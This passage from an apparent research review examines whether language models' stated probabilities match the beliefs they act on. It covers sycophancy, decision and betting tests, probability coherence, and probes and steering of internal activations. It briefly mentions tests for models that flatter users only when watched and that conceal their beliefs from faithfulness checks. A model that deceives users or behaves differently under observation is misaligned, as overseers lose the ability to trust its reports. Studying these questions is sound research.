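One way to test whether a model is going along with the user while keeping its original estimate is to change who sees the answer. Such a model should return to its own answer when the user can't see it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The models could identify who would see the answer, and the researchers also checked whether the models could use that information in a separate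 game where it affected the score.

This counts against deliberate flattery, but training could also have made the models tend to agree regardless of audience. The experiment also recorded only answers. Nobody seems to have repeated it with stated probabilities, which could move toward the user's view even if the answer stayed the same.

*Not One Belief* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities during the same conversation and found that the two can disagree. In one condition, the token probability of Qwen2.5-7B's answer rose in 172 of 200 cases while its stated confidence didn't, and in 51 of these its stated confidence fell. Other models showed different patterns. When the two signals disagree like this, at least one of them isn't tracking a single underlying estimate, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

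A model's stated confidence can also stay about the same when its answer changes. In one condition of *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a user repeated the same assertion three times, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave up correct answers at an adjusted rate of 61 percentage points. Its average stated confidence rose by 0.033. The average looks stable only because the model's confidence refers to its new answer after a switch. If a model states 0.90 for answer A and later 0.90 for answer B, its implied probability for A has fallen from 0.90 to at most 0.10, a shift of at least 4.4 in log-odds. To measure the effect of pressure, researchers need to keep asking for the model's confidence in the same answer.

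In other cases, stated confidence tends to decline before a model changes its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found this when it tracked confidence on a scale from 0 to 5 over several rounds of persuasion. But asking models for their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, so the measurement affected the result.

### Before and after preference training

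Several studies compare how models respond to users at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished ones. It measured the probability the models gave each answer letter, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". This separated how much a claim shifted the probabilities from how strongly the model had favoured its original answer.

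The distinction between switching answers and shifting log-odds matters because post-training tends to make answer probabilities more extreme. Suppose a base model's answer is ahead by 1 in log-odds and a post-trained model's answer is ahead by 3. If a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the other answer in both models, only the base model will switch.

Every base model gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. This is inconsistent with Bayes' rule, under which the same evidence should overturn a weak belief more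 easily than a strong one.

Some of the later versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, so preference training can't be the only cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

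*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for OLMo 3 7B, one of the same models. The model's rate of agreement with users more than doubled during DPO, the preference-training stage. The choice of test could explain much of this conflict. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo's scores after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 61% to 84%, so they could not have doubled. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's theory is consistent with both results because it predicts more sycophancy only where agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

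These comparisons measured answers, judgements of written replies or token probabilities, but not stated probabilities, so it remains unknown whether preference training makes a model's stated probability more sensitive to the user's opinion. The OLMo and Tülu developers have published models from each training stage. Researchers could run BASIL's three prompts on them, with the user's reliability stated, and compare each shift in stated probability with the shift Bayes' rule requires.

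## Do decisions and probability judgements agree with the stated number?

If a model's stated probability reports the belief it acts on, its decisions should fit that probability. Researchers test this by asking a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another. But decisions also depend on aims. A model that puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 10% and still diagnoses it may have misreported its belief, or it may be treating a missed diagnosis as much worse than a false alarm.

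### What the decision adds to the number

Yamin and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's aims. If the stated probability is the belief behind a decision, it already reflects everything the model used to judge whether the patient is ill. Once we know that probability, also knowing the decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill.

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. In a separate conversation about each patient, it diagnoses the disease in 40 and rules it out in 60. If the model had no information beyond the 30%, about 30% of each group should be ill. If instead 20 of the 40 are ill (50%) but only 10 of the 60 (17%), the model has distinguished between patients even though it gave them all the same probability.

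The test applies to any decision maker that tends to prefer options with a higher expected value, even if it chooses with some randomness. It also applies to one that balances expected value against staying close to a default policy, as the RLHF objective does. A model that picked both its numbers and its actions at random would pass too, so Yamin and colleagues also require that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift toward actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

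The study used four medical settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The first two used real patient data, and the others used probability networks built by a paediatric expert. For 200 patients in each setting, the models stated the probability of the condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition.

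| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

All 16 combinations failed a statistical test of the condition, so the stated probabilities left out some information that the decisions used. The omission was small on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, except on heart disease. Choices mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This was clear in nine combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly failed to show it.

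This test can't detect the simplest kind of polarisation. If a model doubled the log-odds of every probability before printing it, patients with equal numbers would still have equal numbers, and the result would be the same. Correcting the numbers for miscalibration didn't remove the failures either. A model can fail because its stated number varies randomly or loses detail, as when it prints 95 for cases it can tell apart. It also reasons afresh in each conversation, so its decision may rest on a consideration that never came up when it stated the probability. A failure is therefore weak evidence that a model is concealing its belief, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass.

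The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule that gives the best expected score for honest answers. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did between repeats of the ordinary prompt. These models don't seem to have a more honest number that they give only when accuracy is scored, although a habit from training could persist despite the new instruction.

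### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder asked whether one hidden belief could account for many different answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 separate prompts. One asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and two asked for coarser judgements, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. For each decision, Smolin and Wilder fitted

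log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where z is the model's hidden belief about the case. Each kind of decision has its own a and b, but all 16 answers about a case share a single z. After fitting the formula on some cases, they took new ones, inferred z from part of the answers and predicted the rest.

For the most capable of the nine models, these predictions correctly ordered pairs of differing answers about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve than the formula, did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

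For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measured performance above chance, which is 50%, so if the other answers together ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ordered 87%, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The models printed this probability in a JSON field after reasoning in prose, so even if the JSON format changed the scale of the numbers, they kept most of their information.

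### Thresholds, costs and bets

A stated probability can be informative and still be consistently more or less extreme than the model's belief. The 90% result can't rule this out because Smolin and Wilder anchor the hidden scale to the stated probability. Their formula defines z so that a model with belief z states z on average. Suppose a model doubles the log-odds of every belief when it states it, so that it acts on a belief of 0.80 but prints 0.94. The fitted z would be 0.94, every b would be half as large, and the predictions would be just as good.

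Twelve of the decisions test the scale by specifying when the model should say "yes". For example, one prompt tells it to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another penalises a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm, and a third offers a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. For a model that maximises its expected score, all three set the same threshold, 1/(4 + 1) = 20%. Smolin and Wilder also used ratios of 2, 9 and 19.

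If a model acts on its real belief but distorts the number it states, its decisions will appear to switch at the wrong place:

| Instructed threshold | Apparent threshold if stated log-odds are doubled | Apparent threshold if stated log-odds are halved |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 20% | 41% |
| 20% | 6% | 33% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 19% |

Smolin and Wilder plotted the apparent thresholds of three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to the instructed values and largely unaffected by framing. Those of Qwen3 32B and especially the small Gemma 3 4B were further off, and they depended on whether the prompt described a probability, a cost or a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. Risk aversion could justify this, so it doesn't necessarily indicate confused beliefs.

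GPT-5.6 Terra's result is the best evidence so far that a current model's stated probabilities match those it acts on. However, no threshold was above 33.3%, so the test provides little evidence about the top of the scale, where models state 95 and 100. The models also reasoned before each decision. If a model writes "about 25% likely" in its reasoning and compares that with the threshold, any exaggeration in its written probabilities will affect both the decision and the stated number, so the two will still agree. Agreement would then show that the model acts on the numbers it writes, but not whether those numbers overstate its evidence.

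### Answering when abstaining would score better

Other experiments have found decisions that conflict badly with stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, deducted λ points for a wrong one and gave nothing for abstaining. As with the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed, answering is worthwhile only above a certain confidence, here λ/(1 + λ). A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above about 91% when the penalty is 10, or about 99% when it is 100.

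They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and grade-school maths. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their average stated confidence didn't change with the penalty. The table gives results for four models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a model that gets every question wrong scores nearly −1 and one that always abstains scores 0.

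| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score | Score if stated confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

DeepSeek's average confidence of 0.76 was far below what these penalties required, yet only 12% of its decisions fitted its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it. The last column is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because much of the improvement comes from answering less often. All ten models would still have scored below zero on this exam if they had followed their stated confidence, so they would have done better by never answering.

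The share of fitting decisions isn't a pure measure of honesty either. If a model always claimed 100% confidence and always answered, all its decisions would fit. Qwen had the worst score, but its 49% share of fitting decisions is the highest of these four, partly because its stated confidence was so high that answering was often consistent with it.

The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, because it asked for their "best answer" and a confidence level after offering the option to abstain. But their behaviour hardly changed when Wang and colleagues explicitly told them to abstain if their confidence was too low. This looks more like a trained habit of answering than a misunderstanding. We would expect such a habit from the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues described, which give no credit for "I don't know".

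### Betting against the stated probability

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model the market's probability and an imaginary $100 to bet. If a model states 75% and a contract that pays $1 for "yes" costs 60 cents, the model should buy "yes". To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) of the $100, or $37.50.

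Each model picked the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and in some versions of the test the GPT models picked the other side more often than not. Models picked the same side about 90% of the time whether Pal and colleagues told them to maximise money or its logarithm, so the choices weren't random.

To check that the models understood betting, the researchers first had them bet on a fair coin with the market's probability of heads at 25% or 75%. All but Gemma 2 9B always picked the right side. But this test is unusually easy, because a model can pass by always buying the cheaper contract. It also can't detect a habit of backing the likelier outcome, because heads and tails are equally likely. On a real question, a model that puts the chance of "yes" at 75% should bet on "no" if "yes" costs 90 cents. If it buys "yes" because that outcome is more likely, it has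 made a betting mistake, but its stated 75% may still be its actual estimate.

The models also saw the market's probability only when they had to bet. A sensible forecaster would then move their own estimate toward the market's, which could explain smaller bets but less easily explains bets on the opposite side.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could call a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They mostly searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence. Pal and colleagues didn't require a particular cut-off for "unsure", so a model could have got a perfect score whether it interpreted the word cautiously or boldly.

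Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent in their actions, with an average correlation of 0.17. Stated confidence had lower average consistency (0.36) than resampling (0.61), though the two were about equally well calibrated. But those averages come from different tests. They used stated confidence for the bets and searches, and resampling only to predict whether open models would keep an answer when a user challenged it. The gap may therefore reflect differences in task difficulty.

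### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. The strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested came out in 2026, while Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Wang and colleagues mostly used small or mid-sized ones. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were less consistent in much the same way.

The decisions were also different. Recommending a kidney test and declining to recommend one are both ordinary replies, but abstaining means withholding the kind of reply that training usually rewards. Points in a prompt also affect a model's decision only if it treats the scoring rule as an instruction. "Screen the patient if the probability is at least 20%" includes the threshold, whereas a model told that "a wrong answer costs 10 points" must first work out that it needs 91% confidence to answer.

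The same behaviour can even score well on one measure and badly on another. Smolin and Wilder's ranking score leaves out pairs of cases in which the model made the same decision. A model that answered every question regardless of the penalty would therefore lose no marks on that score. Its behaviour would show up only as a threshold far from the instructed one.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high. Such stated probabilities are faithful but inaccurate, and the bad decisions that follow from them are evidence of their faithfulness. To find out how far the disagreement depends on the models, researchers could test the same current model with both Wang and colleagues' penalties and Smolin and Wilder's thresholds, using questions for which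 it states probabilities up to 100%.

### Can we call it a posterior?

A number that guides decisions still might not be a posterior, because posteriors for related claims have to obey the laws of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather on a random day in England. One of the rules they checked was

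P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0

The probability that a day is rainy and the probability that it is cold without rain must add up to the probability that it is rainy or cold. The models' estimates of the first two added up to more than the third, as people's do. The excess was smaller for larger models, but no model was fully coherent.

Hedging would produce this pattern. Suppose a model has coherent beliefs of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.70 for these events but reports 0.8 times each belief plus 0.1, which pulls everything toward 0.5:

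| Event | Belief | Reported, pulled toward 0.5 | Reported, log-odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold but not rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| First two minus the third | 0 | 0.10 | −0.29 |

The hedged reports add up to 0.10 too much, while polarised ones would add up to too little. Zhu and Griffiths favour hedging as the explanation, based on a theory of human judgement in which people imagine a few samples of an event and blend the result with a prior centred on 0.5. The same theory predicts which rules the models will seem to obey. For example, P(rainy) + P(cold) − P(both) − P(either) should stay at zero, because the pull toward 0.5 adds 0.1 twice and subtracts it twice. The models' averages for this kind of rule were close to zero. Random variation that pushes low numbers up and high numbers down could have the same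 effect, so these results don't prove hedging, but they are evidence against the idea that RLHF-tuned models always polarise their probabilities.

Current models do much better on a harder test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked about something that depended on a hidden fact. For example, the truth of a report might depend on whether its source is careful, which the model has to judge from the source's past reports. If the model gives the source a 0.7 chance of being careful, and the report a 0.8 chance of being true if it is and 0.4 if it isn't, then the report's overall probability must be

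0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. For the small Claude Haiku 5.5, the average gap was 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 points near the middle of the scale. In the example, a direct answer of 0.75 would produce a gap of about that size.

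Some of these gaps came from the wording of the question. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but when Potash asked the questions in three different ways, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero while many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several replies would help much more with GLM than with Gemini. Where gaps persisted, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its calculated ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower.

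A model can have small gaps even if its scale is distorted. If a model doubled the log-odds of all the numbers in the example, it would state 0.82 directly while its other answers implied 0.84, so it would look almost coherent even though its stated number was 14 points too high. Potash could check accuracy separately because the records determined the true probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was 0.34 in log-odds, about four times its incoherence. Incoherence was still a useful warning sign, because answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth in every model, and a user can measure the gaps without knowing the truth.

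Some of this consistency doesn't require preference training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested models that had only been pretrained and found that larger ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues found that recent reasoning models can even approximate posteriors that have no exact formula when they can run code.

A model's best estimate isn't always the posterior that its other statements imply. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several ways for a model to update on evidence. They measured how far each update departed from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen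 and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

For example, suppose a model starts from even odds that a patient is ill and states that a test result is nine times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy. Bayes' rule then gives 90%. If the result is really only 1.5 times as likely, the right answer is 60%, and a stated 65% is closer to the truth than the 90% implied by the model's assumptions. The 65% is a poor posterior given those assumptions, but a good summary of what the model has learned about similar cases.

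### Do models have credences at all?

All these tests assume that a model has a degree of belief, or credence, for its stated probability to report. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models, and that models plausibly have them, though the evidence is inconclusive. Their main concern is that, even if models have credences, stated probabilities, token probabilities and repeated samples may not track them. Most published claims about a model's confidence would then be false.

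The disagreements between these measures make that doubt hard to dismiss. Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods of measuring confidence may be faulty, and that models may have no fixed confidence that they use when they act. They think both explanations probably apply to the conflicts they found.

Interpretationists reply that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough, so we shouldn't look for a credence behind the behaviour. Smolin and Wilder take this view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, there would be a good case that GPT-5.6 Terra has credences about kidney patients, and a weaker case for Gemma 3 4B. Incoherence doesn't rule out beliefs, since people also change their choices when a question is reworded and break the laws of probability, and we still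 say that they have beliefs.

A sceptic can object that the 16 answers might agree because all 16 prompts contain the same facts about the case. If a patient is 70 and has diabetes, any competent reply will treat kidney disease as more likely, and the hidden z could be a summary of the patient rather than a state of the model. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this objection but don't rule it out. If different decisions relied on different facts about the patient, a single number shouldn't have predicted them so well. The decisions of capable models also had little connection to the true outcome once z was known. An interpretationist would add that responding to the facts in this unified way is having a belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still refuse to call z a belief. Someone who thinks a belief must be a particular state inside the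 network would need evidence from the network itself.

If models have credences, these may belong to the model or only to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some of the belief therefore forms while the model is replying, and a user who asks twice can get two different probabilities, each faithful to the reasoning before it.

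## Evidence from inside the network

A model that states 95% for nearly every answer may still contain information about which answers are wrong. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence in its trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activations reached 0.84. If the network already holds a better estimate than the one it states, developers could fix much of the overconfidence by changing how it produces the stated number.

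### Probes and interventions

For every token, a network computes a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, and updates the list at each layer. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some quantity from these numbers, typically

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are activations and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples with known outcomes. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the estimate.

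Probes can detect uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model gives the same wrong answer to a maths question in every sample, while its activations lie close to the direction for uncertainty.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change some activations while the model is running and measure the effect on the output. They can add a vector (steering), copy in activations from another run (patching) or substitute an average (ablation).

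The way researchers fit a probe can also make it look better than the stated number. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe and the stated probabilities ranked a forecasting model's answers equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The probe was trained on actual outcomes, and rescaling the stated probabilities with the same outcomes might have improved their calibration just as much. The stronger evidence is that the probe was still better calibrated on questions from two new sources. On one of these, the AUROC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.59.

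### When the model works out its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated whether a model evaluates its answer only when asked for a confidence rating, or has already done so by the time it finishes answering. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to pick one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma had to reply without reasoning.

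A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the request, which comes later. If they influence the rating, the model must have done some of the evaluation before the request.

To steer the model, Kumaran and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Steering also worked at the final colon, just before the model writes its rating, but mostly in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token immediately after the line break.

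Erasing the answer by replacing its activations with averages lowered confident ratings to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations only at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

The researchers also transplanted the line break's activations from one question to another, to test whether they stored only the answer. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activations must carry information specific to confidence.

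Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism through which one token draws on the activations of earlier ones. Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant token. In a shorter version of the prompt, blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. The model therefore retrieves an evaluation it has already stored, partly at the line break, rather than working out its confidence from scratch at the last moment.

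Tokens other than the line break must also pass on information about the answer, because 40% of ratings still changed when only the line break could attend to it, compared with 70% when no later token could. Many of these other tokens belong to the request, so some evaluation could happen after the model has been asked. The prompt also began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given earlier, which may have made it more likely to evaluate the answer.

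The main findings held on maths and exam questions and in Qwen 2.5 7B, and mostly held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Ablating the line break had no effect in Magistral, probably because the information was also spread through its written reasoning.

### A self-assessment, but of what?

A simpler theory is that stated confidence measures fluency, meaning how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with six summaries of those token probabilities, including the average and the lowest. Together they explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, Gemma's ratings of the same questions in an earlier run explained 40%.

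Intervening just before the answer, at the position that produces its first token, also left the ratings unchanged. Both results support the view that the model assesses its answer rather than just registering how fluent it is.

However, this self-assessment was no more accurate than the token probabilities. The average token probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for its ratings. The extra information in the ratings must therefore have been mostly about something other than correctness.

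A follow-up by Kumaran, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Gemma 4 31B answered multiple-choice questions and later chose whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". A probe using activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen this choice, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about as good as combining the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. On these questions, then, there was little sign that the network contained a better estimate of correctness than its outputs provided.

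Even when stated confidence is a good estimate, it can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts whether the model is correct. If a model answers only when its estimate is above 50%, the estimate will predict its decisions perfectly but will sometimes be wrong about the answer. Kumaran therefore took the stated confidence of four models and removed the part that their token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but not their correctness (0.49). This supports the commitment theory if token probabilities capture nearly all of a model's evidence about correctness, which is a strong assumption.

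### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in models that had not been through RLHF. They fitted one probe to predict how often a base model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, using its activations just before it began to answer. They fitted another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

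The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry correlated quantities, just as a table can list height and weight in separate columns even though taller people tend to be heavier.

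Miao and Ungar addressed much of this problem by comparing sets of ten directions. After they removed the ten that best predicted accuracy, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its original performance. The directions that predicted accuracy explained less than 6% of the variation in stated confidence. So the base model's stated confidence depended little on the information that best predicted whether it would succeed.

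When Miao and Ungar instead defined each direction as a difference between average activations, the similarity rose to 0.26 in one layer. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this reversal to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they report using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have changed those activations, though the request for a solution may have.

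Steering along the direction for stated confidence also raised or lowered the average confidence that models stated. In the tuned Qwen, the average fell from 88% to 39% when steered one way and rose to 99% when steered the other. Vectors taken from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions too, so the mechanism for stating high or low confidence existed before post-training and survived it.

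Finally, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer the model on each question. On maths problems, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.03 and Qwen's from 0.36 to 0.11. Miao and Ungar conclude that miscalibration is a failure to read out information the model already has. The result shows that the information was available. But the probe was trained on correct and incorrect solutions, and steering made the model print the probe's estimate, which the model may never have used as its own measure of confidence.

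### The parts that push the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that produce high stated confidence in wrong answers. They had 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. To avoid relying on a single printed number, they measured confidence as the network's average raw score for high numbers, such as 80 and 90, minus its average raw score for low ones, such as 10 and 20.

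They then replaced a model's wrong answer with the correct one and selected the cases where this made its confidence fall sharply. They traced the difference to activations in a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Much the same components appeared for different sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers in these cases.

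The description "overconfidence circuit" suggests that these components respond to errors, but a control experiment points elsewhere. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", when the right answer was "politician". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement answer:

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.5 |
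| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.2 |
| Another plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.7 |

Replacing the model's own answer lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the new answer was true, false or absurd. Kim and Kang found that models' stated confidence also favoured their own answers, but less strongly. Zhao and colleagues searched only among wrong answers, so the components they found may well raise confidence in right answers too.

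They also set aside cases where inserting the correct answer made the model more confident. Those cases relied on different components, and the two top-ten lists had none in common. The network therefore seems to have some route by which a correct answer can raise the rating, although that route doesn't always determine the rating.

Weakening the top ten components improved calibration. On questions about obscure facts, the best setting cut Qwen's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. But lowering every confidence rating could have done this, and the study didn't report AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. In four comparisons, Platt scaling, which adjusts the printed confidence using known outcomes, gave a lower ECE than any of the interventions. The interventions are evidence about what causes high ratings, but they don't show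 that the models held a better-informed estimate internally.

### How these findings fit together

A model's self-assessment can determine the confidence it states and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues showed where much of that stated confidence comes from, while Miao and Ungar measured how closely it follows accuracy. A model can evaluate its answer before anyone asks for a rating and still base that evaluation on cues such as familiarity or whether the answer is its own.

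The studies also took their measurements at different points. Kumaran and colleagues asked tuned models to rate an answer already in their context, whereas Miao and Ungar's base models predicted their success without answering. A model may have better cues once the answer is in its context. But timing is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because in Gemma 4 the directions for commitment and correctness were also almost perpendicular after the model had answered.

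The components that Zhao and colleagues found could belong to the later step that turns a stored evaluation into a number. They act at the position where the model writes its rating, mostly in the middle and later layers, which is roughly where Kumaran and colleagues saw the stored information arrive. If those components raise the number whenever the answer is the model's own, the stated confidence could be a real self-assessment and still be too high. This is a conjecture. Both teams ran some of their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, but neither looked for the other's mechanism.

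### Training Gemma 3 4B to report its success rate

If the problem lies in the output, a little training on the output should help. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a preregistered study by Jon-Paul Cacioli, tested this in April 2026. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli set a confidence target for each question, from 5% if no answers were correct to 95% if all ten were.

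The paper calls these targets self-consistency, but they are success rates, which require an answer key to compute. The training therefore gave Gemma information about its accuracy as well as its uncertainty.

Cacioli planned to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets for stated confidence. The trained model stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time, and its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Under Cacioli's preregistered rules, the project should have stopped there.

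He then made an unplanned change and trained on all 2,000 questions, including those the model got wrong:

| Source of confidence | AUROC on new trivia questions |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence after the planned training | 0.51 |
| Stated confidence after training on all questions | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence after training on shuffled targets | 0.50 |
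| Spread of token probabilities at the start of the answer, before training | 0.70 |
| Best internal probe, before training | 0.84 |

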